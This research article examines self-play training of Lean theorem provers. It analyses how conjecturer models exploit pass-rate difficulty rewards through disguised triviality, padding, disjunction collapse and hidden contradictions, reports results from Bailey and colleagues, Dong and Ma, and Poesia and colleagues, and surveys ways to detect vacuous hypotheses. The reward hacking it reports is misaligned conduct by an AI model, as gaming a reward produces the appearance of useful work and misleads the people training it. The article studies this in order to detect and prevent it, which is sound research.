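No real numbers satisfy `h`, so any conclusion follows from it. The lemma `sq_nonneg` states that squares are never negative, and the three squares in the proof add up to twice the left side of `h` minus twice the right side. The left side therefore cannot be smaller than the right.

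The third conjecture is an obscured instance of `power_below_one`, which the prover proves in 6 of 32 attempts:

```
theorem obscured (x : ℝ) (k : ℕ) (h : |x ^ 2 - 6 * x + 9| < 1) :
    |(x - 3) ^ (2 * k + 4)| < 1 := by
  have h₁ : x ^ 2 - 6 * x + 9 = (x - 3) ^ 2 := by ring
  have h₂ : 2 * k + 4 = 2 * (k + 2) := by ring
  rw [h₁] at h
  rw [h₂, pow_mul]
  exact power_below_one ((x - 3) ^ 2) (k + 2) h (by omega)
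```

The statement is the old lemma with (*x* − 3)² in place of *a* and *k* + 2 in place of *n*. Someone who notices this only has to rearrange the symbols.

The fourth is a sound, hard conjecture that depends on an idea the prover has only partly learned, and the prover proves it in 3 of 32 attempts. All the counts are assumed for illustration, and a strong prover would do better on examples this short. The last column treats each success rate as the true probability of success, so 3 in 32 becomes *p* ≈ 0.094. It leaves out the 30% cut and the Guide. The table assumes that all four statements are textually new and meet the seed-lemma condition.

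| Conjecture | Accepted proofs | Reward for a new theorem | Pass rate within (0, 1/4] | Expected value of 1 − *s* rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open contradiction | 32 of 32 | 1 | No | 0 |
| Hidden contradiction | 3 of 32 | 1 | Yes | 0.45 |
| Obscured instance | 6 of 32 | 1 | Yes | 0.62 |
| Sound, hard conjecture | 3 of 32 | 1 | Yes | 0.45 |

The reward for new theorems is the same for all four. The two pass-rate rules exclude the open contradiction but treat the hidden contradiction exactly like the sound conjecture. The graded rule rewards the obscured instance most, because the prover is less likely to fail all eight attempts at it.

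### Disguised triviality

Pass-rate rewards thus exclude openly trivial conjectures but reward disguised ones. The prover succeeds equally often on the conjecture with the hidden contradiction and on the sound one, so both produce the same distribution of verdicts. Any reward computed from the verdicts alone therefore has the same average for both, whatever its formula. Narrowing the window or increasing the number of attempts would raise or lower both averages together. Telling the two conjectures apart requires information about the statement or the content of its proofs.

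Padding is an especially convenient way to disguise a trivial conjecture because the conjecturer can choose how many clauses to add. Suppose again that the prover proves each routine clause 90% of the time, independently of the others. One such clause has a pass rate far above Dong and Ma's window and an expected value of only 0.10 under the graded rule. Joining fourteen of them with "and" lowers the pass rate to 0.9¹⁴, about 0.23, which is inside the window and gives an expected value of 0.65, almost the maximum. The conjecturer can therefore reach the ideal difficulty without any new idea. When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide and trained the conjecturer on the difficulty reward alone, it did begin to write long, complex conclusions.

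Restatements earn reward when the original statement is hard for the prover. If the prover proves a theorem in 10% of attempts, it will probably prove a copy with renamed variables about as often, and the copy falls inside the rewarded window. Dong and Ma prompt the conjecturer with proved theorems, so a near-copy of the prompt can earn reward. Bailey and colleagues prompt it with unsolved problems, and a copy of an unsolved problem will usually have no accepted proof and earn nothing. But their difficulty formula scores each conjecture separately, so it would give many copies of a high-scoring conjecture the same high score.

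Whether an easy statement looks hard also depends on the prover's tools and limits. In their Isabelle experiments, Dong and Ma disabled several powerful tactics, including `metis` and `smt`, to save computing time. A statement that one of these tactics proves at once may still have a low pass rate for a prover that cannot use it. They also limited each output to 1,024 tokens, so a prover would fail on a routine proof that needed more.

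Contradictions could also come from the human-supplied problems. To remove unprovable problems from their target set, Bailey and colleagues asked a language model whether each problem was solvable. They told the model that a problem with contradictory premises is solvable, because it is vacuously true. That is correct for their purpose, but it leaves vacuous problems among the targets. A conjecturer asked for an easier problem related to one of these could copy its premises and produce another vacuous statement, though they do not report this happening.

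A hidden contradiction can still be useful for training. To show that the hypotheses of `hidden` are impossible, the prover has to prove that *a*² + *b*² + *c*² is at least *ab* + *bc* + *ca*, a standard inequality that may help it elsewhere. But the conjecturer could have stated the inequality directly, and the prover may waste attempts on the irrelevant conclusion. Contradictions that are hard to find because of clutter don't have this benefit.

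Each disguise also stops earning reward during training, because the prover learns to recognize it. The conjecturer then has to write either a better conjecture or a better disguise, and the pass-rate formula rewards both equally. The conjecturer learns whichever it can produce more easily.

### The seed-lemma condition

Dong and Ma's rule depends on whether a proof uses the seed lemma, as well as on the number of accepted proofs. This excludes some vacuous conjectures. Suppose the seed lemma concerns prime numbers, and the conjecture assumes that an integer is both negative and positive. The usual proof calls `omega` and doesn't use the lemma, so the conjecture would fail the condition even if a cluttered version of it had a suitable pass rate.

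The condition is much weaker when the lemma is common. In one of Dong and Ma's examples, the seed lemma is `sq_nonneg`, and the proof of the seed theorem passes it as a hint to `nlinarith`, a tactic for nonlinear inequalities. The proof of `hidden` above has the same form, and it meets the condition because the contradiction depends on squares being non-negative.

The prover can prove a vacuous statement without first identifying the contradiction in the hypotheses. The tactic `nlinarith` proves an inequality by adding its negation to the hypotheses and searching for a contradiction. If the hypotheses are already inconsistent, it can succeed without using the negated conclusion. A prover that often tries `nlinarith` with a few squares as hints will therefore prove some vacuous statements the same way it proves ordinary inequalities.

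Dong and Ma observed that `sq_nonneg` and a similar lemma, `mul_self_nonneg`, occur far more often than other lemmas. They cap the prompts for each lemma at one-tenth of the number of seed proofs. The cap reduces the number of prompts with an undemanding lemma but does not make the condition stricter for those that remain. A single accepted proof that uses the lemma still satisfies the condition, whatever the other proofs contain.

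As an exception, the procedure adds a fixed trivial lemma, `theorem true: True`, to the lemmas from each seed proof with probability one half, so that the conjecturer can write statements without a particular direction. The same limit of one-tenth then applies to this lemma. A normal proof has no reason to cite the lemma, so if the condition applies literally, nearly every conjecture written from a prompt containing it is rejected, and these conjectures can train the prover but hardly ever the conjecturer. If every proof counts as using the trivial lemma, the condition excludes nothing, and a contradiction unrelated to the seed theorem only has to fall within the pass-rate window and pass the later filter. Dong and Ma do not say which interpretation they used.

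In Isabelle, an added check rejects a conjecture if the tool `solve_direct` finds it equivalent to the seed theorem. It catches some restatements but does not test whether a conjecture's hypotheses can hold.

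## What conjecturers produced in long training runs

The reward formula alone does not determine which kind of degenerate conjecture a conjecturer learns to write. The most direct evidence comes from Bailey and colleagues, who trained the same conjecturer with and without a check on the quality of its statements and found that it learned to pad them when there was no check.

### Four versions of one experiment

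The prover, the conjecturer and the Guide all started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained heavily on Lean. The targets came from a large collection of problems, ranging from school to undergraduate level, that language models had translated into Lean. Bailey and colleagues removed problems that two existing provers solved easily and any whose negation one of those provers could prove. They drew 5,000 of the rest at random and discarded those that a language model judged unprovable, which left 3,323.

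In each round, the conjecturer wrote one statement for each unsolved target, and the prover made eight attempts at every target and conjecture. The main run lasted more than 200 rounds. The baseline was a prover trained by reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

| Version | Target in the conjecturer's prompt | Guide's score in the reward | Conjecturer trained | Targets solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
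| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most |
| No Guide | Yes | No | Yes | Fewer than the full method |
| Frozen conjecturer | Yes | No | No | Fewer than without the Guide |
| No target in the prompt | No | No | Yes | No more than the baseline |

The version with no target in the prompt also lacks the Guide, so comparing it with the No Guide version, rather than the full method, isolates the effect of the target.

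### Collapse into disjunctions

Fewer than 10% of the targets have a disjunction, a claim of the form "*A* or *B*", as their conclusion. Among the conjectures written without the Guide, the share rose above 80%, and Bailey and colleagues describe it as levelling off near 100%. The conclusions of these conjectures also grew, on average, to nearly ten times the length of the targets' conclusions. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to those of the targets.

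Bailey and colleagues place the collapse at about 4 million model generations, which is somewhere between the 70th and the 150th round at eight proofs per statement. A run of 50 rounds on the same problems would probably have ended before the collapse.

Two conjectures from round 195, both prompted by the same unsolved theorem about side lengths, show the difference. The conjecturer trained with the Guide wrote a related problem that assumes the lengths come in a particular order, which is useful because a proof of the theorem by cases needs such an assumption. The conjecturer trained without the Guide wrote a convoluted statement whose conclusion is a series of clauses joined by "or".

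Disjunctions suit a pass-rate reward for a reason that can be seen in a small example, which is not a model's output:

```
theorem one_of_four (n : ℕ) (h : n % 4 = 3) :
    n ^ 2 % 4 = 3 ∨ n ^ 2 % 8 = 5 ∨ n ^ 2 % 4 = 1 ∨ n ^ 2 % 3 = 2 := by
  right; right; left
  simp [Nat.pow_mod, h]
```

The sign % gives the remainder after division. Only *n*² % 4 = 1 can be true here, because the square of an odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 or 8, and no square leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. The proof establishes only that clause.

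A conjecturer that cannot determine which of four clauses is true can join them all in a disjunction. If each clause had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, a single clause would be true half the time and the disjunction 94% of the time. False statements earn no reward, so the conjecturer gains by including more clauses. The disjunction can still be hard to prove. If only one clause is true and the prover guesses which, it succeeds about a quarter of the time, close to the rate that earns the highest average difficulty reward. This would explain why the conjecturer began writing disjunctions and many more solvable statements at the same time, but Bailey and colleagues did not test the explanation.

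### What the collapse cost

The version without the Guide gave the prover more solvable conjectures to train on, yet the prover solved slightly fewer targets. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets solved so far and extrapolated it to unlimited computing power. It levels off at 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a gap of about 53 targets.

That gap is close to the uncertainty in the fitted limits. When they refitted the curve for the full method 100 times on random halves of the data, the limit had a standard deviation of 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. But the gap is a difference between two fitted limits, and if each has an independent error of 1.1 points, the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, as large as the gap. Leaving out the last 30% of the data also lowered the limit for the full method by 1.6%.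 They report no repeated runs that would show how much the results vary by chance.

The observed results are better evidence than the extrapolation because the full method was ahead at every point in training. But these points are not independent, since a cumulative count carries an early lead forward. The collapse around 4 million generations also cannot explain a lead that began earlier. The Guide scores conjectures for relevance to the target as well as clarity, so some of its benefit may come from keeping them relevant.

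Self-play without the Guide still did much better than the baseline. The baseline solved 1,977 targets (59.5%) in about 4 million generations, 6 points below the fitted limit for self-play without the Guide. One likely reason is that the conjecturer helped the prover solve many targets before collapsing. A target counts as solved once a proof of it is accepted, so degenerate conjectures can slow the growth of the total but can't reduce it. Counting the new targets solved per round after the collapse would show the damage more directly.

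Removing the target from the prompt did more harm than removing the Guide. The conjecturer still produced many difficult but solvable statements, but they were useless for the targets and brought no improvement over the baseline. Bailey and colleagues call these statements degenerate too, but they publish figures for disjunctions and length only for the version without the Guide, so it is unclear whether the statements were padded, trivial or about other mathematics.

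The frozen conjecturer was not trained, so it could not learn to exploit its reward. The prover soon learned to prove the kinds of statement the conjecturer wrote, and the number of useful conjectures fell from round to round. This version beat the baseline but solved fewer targets than the version without the Guide. In this experiment, training a conjecturer on an exploitable reward was better than not training it.

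Self-play can also stall when the conjecturer is not exploiting the reward. In another run, Bailey and colleagues kept the Guide but trained the prover with CISPO, a different reinforcement-learning method. The prover's outputs lost almost all their variety, so the prover tended to prove a statement in all eight attempts or in none. The conjecturer earns no reward in either case, so it had nothing to learn from. The run did no better than CISPO without a conjecturer. A plateau in the number of solved targets therefore does not by itself show that the conjectures are degenerate.

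### Published conjectures from a larger run

Dong and Ma generated far more conjectures, 3.6 million in 48 rounds of training in Lean. They print three from the last round, which they chose by hand to show the quality of the output. One of them is a weakened restatement of its seed theorem, the proved theorem in the conjecturer's prompt:

- Seed: if *x* ≥ 2, then *x* − 1 divides *xᵏ* − 1.
- Conjecture: if *n* > 1, then (*xⁿ* − 1) % (*x* − 1) ≤ 1.

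All the variables are natural numbers, and the seed's variables are renamed here to match the conjecture. For *x* ≥ 2, the seed already settles the matter, because of the factorization

*xⁿ* − 1 = (*x* − 1)(*xⁿ*⁻¹ + … + *x* + 1)

For example, when *x* = 5 and *n* = 3, *x*ⁿ − 1 is 124, which equals 4 × 31. Dividing *x*ⁿ − 1 by *x* − 1 always leaves a remainder of 0, but the conjecture is only that the remainder is at most 1. When *x* is 2 or 3, that bound holds whatever number is divided, because the divisor is 1 or 2.

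The conjecture also allows *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, which the seed excludes. In both cases, *x* − 1 and *xⁿ* − 1 are 0 in the natural numbers. Lean defines the remainder of *a* divided by 0 as *a*, so the remainder is again 0. These two cases add only a reliance on Lean's conventions. Dong and Ma call the conjecture unusual and say its bound is not tight, but they suggest that it may help the model connect techniques from algebra and number theory.

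Another of the three is a generalization. Its seed is the inequality 1 + *x*² ≤ (1 + *x*)² for *x* between 0 and 1, and the conjecture is

(1 + *x*)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + *xⁿ*

for the same *x* and every whole number *n* ≥ 1. Setting *n* = 1 gives (1 + *x*)² ≥ 1 + *x*, which implies the seed because *x* ≥ *x*² in this range. The conjecture is still quite easy. Bernoulli's inequality, a standard result, makes the left side at least 1 + 2*nx*, which is at least 1 + *x* and therefore at least 1 + *xⁿ*. It is also far from tight, since *x* = 1 gives 4ⁿ ≥ 2.

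The remaining example adds little to its seed, although it looks like a generalization. The seed gives the sum of a series whose terms are (1/4)ᵏ times √5/4, and the conjecture replaces √5/4 with a variable *a*, where 0 < *a* ≤ 1. Dividing both sides of the seed by √5/4 and multiplying by *a* proves the conjecture, and setting *a* = √5/4 in the conjecture gives back the seed. The limits on *a* are unnecessary, because the formula holds for every real number.

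Two more outputs appear in an appendix, where Dong and Ma use them to show the format of the conjecturer's inputs and outputs. They do not say when in training the model wrote them or whether they earned reward. Both concern positive real numbers *a*, *b* and *c* with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1. The simpler one concludes:

*a*/*a*² + *b*/*b*² + *c*/*c*² ≥ 3/4, and
1/(*a* + *b* + *c*)² + 1/(*b* + *c* + *a*)² + 1/(*c* + *a* + *b*)² ≥ 3/4

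In the first line, *a*/*a*² is 1/*a*, which is greater than 1 because *a* is less than 1. The same holds for *b* and *c*, so the sum is greater than 3. Each denominator in the second line is the square of 1, so that line reduces to 3 ≥ 3/4. The statement is padded, because its two conclusions and six fractions contain no idea that a prover would need to learn.

The other output claims that

*a*³/(*ab*) + *b*³/(*bc*) + *c*³/(*ca*) ≥ 1 − *a*² − *b*² − *c*²

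Cancelling the common factors turns the left side into *a*²/*b* + *b*²/*c* + *c*²/*a*, which is at least *a* + *b* + *c* = 1 by a standard inequality. The right side is less than 1, so the conjecture is a weaker form of that inequality with unsimplified fractions. A prover may still have to find the standard inequality to prove the conjecture.

None of the five conjectures has contradictory hypotheses, but this is very weak evidence about the other 3.6 million. Even if all five had been chosen at random, finding no contradictions would be compatible with a rate as high as 45%, and three of them were picked for their quality.

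The conjectures were useful overall, whatever share of them was degenerate. At the end of the run, Dong and Ma retrained the pretrained model they had started from on accepted proofs, with and without the proofs of conjectures. Including the conjecture proofs raised the share of problems solved within 128 attempts from 58.3% to 61.2% on miniF2F, a collection of mostly high-school problems, and from 17.4% to 19.5% on ProofNet. The training data did not include either collection's test problems.

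Dong and Ma also saw the conjecturer's range narrow in early experiments. After several rounds, most of its conjectures were about algebraic manipulation, even when the seed theorems included number theory. They attribute this partly to the large share of inequalities in LeanWorkbook, and they introduced the weighting by similarity to unproved problems to counter it. A conjecturer can lose variety in this way without producing duplicates, since a thousand inequalities can all be different.

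### Trivial conjectures in a small system

An older, much smaller experiment found trivial conjectures as well as padded ones. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) trained a model of about 8 million parameters that started from random weights and was given only the axioms of its subject. Separate runs covered propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. Each run had five rounds of 200 conjectures, which is short by later standards.

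The system measures difficulty by how unlikely the current model is to produce the proof it found. It labels the least likely tenth of the proofs in a batch "hard" and the most likely half "trivial". It then trains the conjecturer to write statements that match a given label, and prompts it for hard ones.

In the early rounds, the model could prove only 10–20% of its conjectures, but a failed proof search still proves other facts along the way. Hindsight relabelling treats those facts as if they had been the goal and adds them and their proofs to the training data. For example, a search that fails to prove the false statement 2 + 1 = 0 may produce a proof of 2 + 1 = 3.

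Without hindsight relabelling, the conjecturer in all three subjects ended up proposing only easy statements. In arithmetic, the share of conjectures that the model could prove rose sharply, but Poesia and colleagues found that most of these conjectures were trivial. The conjecturer kept producing statements with new text by combining assumptions that the proof did not need, and the most common conclusion was often 0 = 0.

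The labels may have made this worse. They are relative to the batch, so even if every proved statement is trivial, the least likely tenth of the proofs still gets the label "hard". The conjecturer then trains on trivial statements as examples of hard ones.

Some of these conjectures may also have been vacuous, since a conjecturer that often proposes false equations such as 2 + 1 = 0 could easily use one as an assumption. But proving 0 = 0 does not require a contradiction, so the success of these conjectures does not show that the model had learned to exploit contradictions.

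With hindsight relabelling, the conjectures did become harder, mostly by becoming longer. In group theory, the average proof grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 steps to 9. Early conjectures included *e* = *e*, where *e* is the identity element, which leaves any element unchanged when multiplied by it. In the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was:

if *e* = (*g*⁻¹)², then *e*² = *e*(*e*(*e*((*g*⁻¹)²)))

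Deleting the redundant copies of *e* turns the conclusion into *e* = (*g*⁻¹)², which is the hypothesis. The nine steps of the proof remove padding that the conjecturer added.

Poesia and colleagues say the statements grew longer because the system's library was fixed. The model could not save a theorem and cite it later, so every proof had to start from the axioms, and the easiest way to make a statement harder was to make it more complicated. This explanation does not directly apply to the later experiments, in which the prover could cite Mathlib. Chen and Li nevertheless treat the long statements from Poesia and colleagues' system and the artificially complicated ones that Dong and Ma filter out as the same problem.

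As the model trained on its own conjectures, it proved more theorems from a logic textbook and from a game that teaches Lean, despite the padding in those conjectures. It had seen none of these theorems in training.

### Missing counts of contradictions and duplicates

Under the reward formulas, a conjecturer could earn reward by writing conjectures whose hypotheses contain hidden contradictions. Poesia and colleagues, Dong and Ma, and Bailey and colleagues do not describe a trained conjecturer that learned to do this, or report how many of their conjectures had contradictory hypotheses. In the documented collapses, conjecturers wrote padded statements or, in the small system without hindsight relabelling, trivial ones.

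The missing counts are weak evidence that contradictory hypotheses were rare, because the published measurements could not have detected them. The share of disjunctions and the length of conclusions describe only what comes after the hypotheses, so both figures would have looked the same if the conjecturer had begun to write contradictory hypotheses. The growing number of solvable conjectures is also consistent with that possibility.

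Some indirect evidence suggests that contradictions were at least not conspicuous. Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's instructions by doing a long test run, reading the conjectures, and adding penalties for the flaws they noticed. The final instructions mention trivial lemmas, copies of the target with renamed variables, unnecessary hypotheses and tangled conclusions, but not contradictory hypotheses. A reader would notice an integer that is both negative and positive, but could easily miss a contradiction that takes several lines of algebra to find.

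The number of duplicates is also unreported. Dong and Ma remove exact copies from their training data and, in Isabelle, reject conjectures equivalent to the seed theorem, but they give no count for either. Bailey and colleagues instruct the conjecturer in its prompt not to copy the target or merely rename its variables. This shows that they expected copies or had seen some, but not how common copies were.

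Counts are available for systems that generate statements without training a conjecturer on a prover's results. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) describes a pipeline that uses a language model to write conjectures from Mathlib files. Of 10,950 valid conjectures, 3,776 passed its test for non-triviality, so about two-thirds were trivial by that test. *Lean-GAP* checked translations by five models and flagged 155 statements that claim only that something exists, without placing any real condition on it. The models behind these figures were not trained on pass rates. Such training could make easy statements rarer and hidden contradictions more common.

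Another group could measure the missing rates by rerunning the version without the Guide and examining the hypotheses of a random sample of conjectures from each stage. Bailey and colleagues have published their code, which includes a separate script for each of the three reduced versions and saves the intermediate collections of proofs. If none of 300 conjectures sampled from late in the run had contradictory hypotheses, the rate at that stage would probably be below 1%.

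## How contradictory hypotheses are detected

Counting the vacuous conjectures in a training run requires a test for contradictory hypotheses. A program can try to prove `False` from the hypotheses, check whether a finished proof still compiles when its conclusion is replaced with a meaningless one, or search for values that satisfy the hypotheses. A language model can also read the statement and look for a conflict. No algorithm can determine in every case whether the hypotheses are contradictory.

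### The precedent in hardware verification

Engineers who verify hardware met the same problem in the 1990s. They use model checking, in which a program explores every state a circuit design can reach and determines whether a specification holds. For example, a specification might require that every request eventually receives a grant. If a fault in the design prevents any requests from occurring, the specification holds and the program reports success, even though the check hasn't shown whether the circuit would grant a request.

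Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported in 1997 that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment. The figure comes from their experience with specifications that engineers wrote, so it does not estimate the rate for a trained conjecturer, but it suggests that conditions that never hold are common even when nobody is rewarded for writing them.

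A specification passes vacuously if some part of it could be replaced with anything without changing the result. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi later showed that one well-chosen replacement is enough to test a part. For the grant in "every request is followed by a grant", the replacement is "false". The specification then requires every request to lead to something impossible, so it holds only if no request ever occurs. If this altered specification also passes, the original passed vacuously. For specifications that passed non-vacuously, Beer and colleagues' program also produced a witness, such as a run of the circuit in which a request occurs and a grant follows.

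The mechanical tests for Lean statements use the same ideas. Two replace the conclusion, and the third looks for a witness. A model checker can in principle always reach an answer because a circuit has finitely many states, but a search in Lean may end without an answer.

### Proving `False` from the hypotheses

Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the first test to their training problems in *DeepSeek-Prover*. They had a language model translate 869,659 competition problems into Lean, and found that some translations were provable only because their hypotheses conflicted. For each translation, they kept the hypotheses, changed the conclusion to `False`, and had their prover attempt the new statement. If the prover succeeded, the hypotheses could not all hold, so they discarded the translation, a step they call hypothesis rejection.

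One discarded translation was about an angle with a given tangent. It also assumed that every complex number *z* satisfies *z*² = −1, *z*³ = −1 and *z*⁶ = 1. The prover refuted this by trying *z* = 1. Without the angle, the proof is:

```
example (h : ∀ z : ℂ, z ^ 2 = -1 ∧ z ^ 3 = -1 ∧ z ^ 6 = 1) :
    False := by
  simpa using h 1
```

Another translation assumed that a fixed number *D* equals the determinant of a matrix with first row *a*, *b*, *c*, for all non-zero values of *a*, *b* and *c*. The determinant is −*a* + 25*b* − 11*c*, which changes with *a*, so no such *D* exists. Xin and colleagues propose a corrected version that defines *D* from *a*, *b* and *c* and still concludes that *D*² = 154. This removes the contradiction but turns a vacuously true statement into a false one, because *a* = *b* = *c* = 1 gives *D* = 13 and *D*² = 169.

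After hypothesis rejection and a separate quality filter, 712,073 statements remained. Xin and colleagues give no count for hypothesis rejection alone, so their figures do not show how many translations were vacuous.

A second search ran alongside each proof search to avoid wasting attempts on false statements. It kept the hypotheses and tried to prove the negation of the conclusion. Contradictory hypotheses imply both the conclusion and its negation, so proving both would show that the statement is vacuous. But both searches stopped as soon as either succeeded, and one proof alone does not reveal the contradiction.

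The conjecture `hidden`, from the comparison of reward formulas above, assumes that *a*² + *b*² + *c*² is less than *ab* + *bc* + *ca* and concludes that *a*³ + *b* < *c*. Hypothesis rejection turns it into:

```
example (a b c : ℝ)
    (h : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 + c ^ 2 < a * b + b * c + c * a) :
    False := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b), sq_nonneg (b - c), sq_nonneg (c - a)]
```

The original proof works unchanged, but the prover has to find it again. Suppose it does so in 3 of 32 attempts, the rate assumed earlier. The probability that eight new attempts all fail is then (29/32)⁸, or about 0.45, and for 32 attempts it is about 0.04. At a success rate of one quarter, which is close to the rate that earns the highest average difficulty reward under Bailey and colleagues' formula, eight attempts still miss one contradiction in ten. The real failure rates may be lower, because a goal of `False`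 directs the prover to the hypotheses. For a sound conjecture, however, all of these extra attempts fail.

For their audit of problem collections, Ammanamanchi and colleagues use a version that takes less compute, trying to refute the hypotheses with only `omega` and `simp`. This catches hypotheses that require an integer to be both negative and positive, but it should miss `hidden`, since `omega` does not handle real numbers and `simp` does not search for the three squares that the proof needs. They certified 398 defects but do not list vacuous theorems separately in their published totals.

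### Recompiling a proof with an opaque goal

The check that Mei and Douglas describe starts from a finished proof, so it needs no new search. It replaces the conclusion with a proposition called `VacQ`, about which Lean knows nothing, and compiles the old proof again. For `hidden`, the result is equivalent to:

```
example (VacQ : Prop) (a b c : ℝ)
    (h : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 + c ^ 2 < a * b + b * c + c * a) :
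    VacQ := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b), sq_nonneg (b - c), sq_nonneg (c - a)]
```

`VacQ` is not an inequality, so the tactic `nlinarith` cannot use it and instead derives a contradiction from the hypotheses. A proof that still compiles with `VacQ` in place of the original conclusion proves that the hypotheses conflict, because `VacQ` could stand for any proposition, including `False`. The proof of `power_below_one`, by contrast, fails at its first step, which rewrites an absolute value that `VacQ` does not contain.

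Mei and Douglas translate existing mathematics, and many of their statements have no proof yet, so the check often cannot run. This is less of a problem in self-play, because a conjecture earns reward only if it has at least one accepted proof. The check then takes one compilation per proof and requires no language model.

The check can miss a contradiction if the proof mentions the conclusion before using the conflict:

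```
example (a b c : ℝ)
    (h : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 + c ^ 2 < a * b + b * c + c * a) :
    a ^ 3 + b < c := by
  apply lt_of_not_ge
  intro _
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b), sq_nonneg (b - c), sq_nonneg (c - a)]
```

The proof's first step restates "less than" as "not greater than or equal to". That step does not apply to `VacQ`, so the altered proof fails to compile and the check passes a vacuous conjecture. Checking every accepted proof reduces this risk, since one proof that ignores the conclusion is enough to show that a conjecture is vacuous.

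A proof also might not use the contradiction. Suppose a conjecture assumes that *x* is both negative and positive and concludes that *x*² ≥ 0. The usual proof cites `sq_nonneg`, which holds for every *x* and does not prove `VacQ`. The conjecture is still vacuous, and hypothesis rejection would easily catch it.

Mei and Douglas combine the opaque goal with a search for proofs by trivial methods, and report the results of the two together. On three collections of existing statements, the combined check raised 39 flags. Thirteen were on statements already labelled incorrect, 5 exposed new defects, and 21 were false alarms. Two collections contain no proofs, so only the search for trivial proofs could run there. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how accurate the opaque goal is.

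### Searching for values that satisfy the hypotheses

A conjecture is not vacuous if at least one set of values satisfies all its hypotheses. Lean's tactic `plausible` normally searches for counterexamples, but it can also search for such values. Reservoir's *Plausible*, the tactic's entry in Lean's package index, demonstrates it on the false claim that any two arrays of equal size are equal. The tactic reports one array containing 0 and another containing 1, and confirms that they satisfy the hypothesis of equal size.

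If the conclusion is `False`, any values that satisfy the hypotheses are a counterexample. Hypothesis rejection can therefore try to prove the same altered statement that `plausible` tries to refute.

The tactic has to generate values of each type and evaluate each condition by computation. Documentation from the verified-zkevm project explains that `plausible` is a version of QuickCheck, a testing library for the language Haskell, and that it can test the claim *i* ≤ *j* for natural numbers because Lean can decide the comparison. Lean has no general procedure for comparing real numbers by computation, so a test of `hidden` has to use integers instead:

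```
example (a b c : ℤ)
    (h : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 + c ^ 2 < a * b + b * c + c * a) :
    False := by
  plausible
```

No integers satisfy `h`, so the tactic discards every sample and eventually gives up. A Japanese guide to Lean's tactics, lean-ja's *plausible*, gives an example with the openly contradictory condition *a* ≠ *a*, where the warning is that the tactic failed 100 times to generate values that met the preconditions. The same warning can appear when suitable values exist but are rare. If 1% of samples satisfy the hypotheses, the probability that none of 100 independent samples does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the inequality in `hidden` were reversed, the search would quickly find values such as *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.

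Replacing real numbers with integers creates another gap. Integers that satisfy `h` would also satisfy it as real numbers, but a failure to find integers says nothing about fractions. Two of Dong and Ma's published conjectures assume that *a*, *b* and *c* are positive real numbers with sum 1. Three positive integers add up to at least 3, so an integer search must fail, yet the hypotheses hold when each number is 1/3. A person or a language model can suggest those values, and Lean can check them:

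```
example : ∃ a b c : ℝ, 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c ∧ a + b + c = 1 :=
  ⟨1/3, 1/3, 1/3, by norm_num⟩
```

Here `norm_num` settles conditions that `plausible` could not evaluate by itself. In a discussion among Lean developers, Wieser and Böving (2024) considered building this ability into `plausible`, which was formerly called `slim_check`. Wieser noted that this would require changing the kind of data the tactic passes internally.

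Isabelle has two tools for the same purpose. Quickcheck tests random values, as `plausible` does. Nitpick translates a statement into a problem about finite structures and uses a solver to search for a structure that refutes the statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that such techniques are hard to transfer to Lean because its types are more complex. For `hidden`, neither tool could find integers that satisfy the hypothesis, and an unsuccessful search would not prove that none exist.

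In research mathematics, the witness needed to show that a theorem's hypotheses can be satisfied may be an elaborate object. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes a Lean formalization about a class of curved spaces that, according to the conjecture, consists of a known family called the Wolf spaces. The main theorems could hold vacuously if the Lean definitions accidentally excluded every space in the class. Constructing the Wolf spaces in Lean would rule this out, but nobody has done so yet. The project gives that construction priority over further reducing the number of published results it assumes without proof. Those assumptions could also make the theorems vacuous, because a published result might be false as stated in Lean.

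### Statements that neither search decides

A proof of `False` from a statement's hypotheses shows that they contradict each other, while values that satisfy all of them show that they are consistent. A failed search for such a proof or such values is inconclusive, so a statement can remain undecided after both searches.

| Hypotheses | Can they hold? | Attempt to prove `False` | Random search for values |
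|---|---|---|---|
| *a*² + *b*² + *c*² < *ab* + *bc* + *ca* | No | Succeeds if the prover finds the three squares | Gives up |
| *a*² + *b*² + *c*² > *ab* + *bc* + *ca* | Yes | Must fail | Succeeds |
| *x*³ + *y*³ + *z*³ = 33, for integers | Yes | Must fail | Almost certain to give up |
| The list of Fresnel zeros by real part | No | Requires a proof about the zeros | Cannot run |

No one knew whether the equation in the third row had a solution until 2019, when Andrew Booker found one in which each number has 16 digits. A random search has practically no chance of finding it. These two tests therefore can't distinguish a conjecture that assumes this equation from one with a contradiction that is too hard for the prover to find.

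A training loop needs a rule for undecided conjectures. If it keeps them, it also keeps contradictions the prover failed to find again. If it requires a witness, it loses sound conjectures whose hypotheses are hard to satisfy or involve objects the search cannot generate. The opaque goal helps with some undecided cases because it recovers a contradiction from a proof the prover has already found.

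### Asking a language model

A language model can examine any statement, including one about infinite sequences or real numbers. Mei and Douglas tested this by altering statements about special functions so that their hypotheses became impossible to satisfy. GPT-5.5 flagged all 20 altered statements, and Opus 4.6 flagged 19. The vacuity check flagged none, probably because the altered statements had no finished proofs to recompile. On the 40 original statements, two of which were labelled incorrect, GPT-5.5 raised 8 flags and Opus 4.6 raised 3.

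These results do not apply directly to self-play. The models were also given the original mathematics in ordinary notation, so they could detect a planted hypothesis because it was missing from the original. A conjecturer's statement has no original to compare against, so the model has to find the conflict by reasoning about the hypotheses alone.

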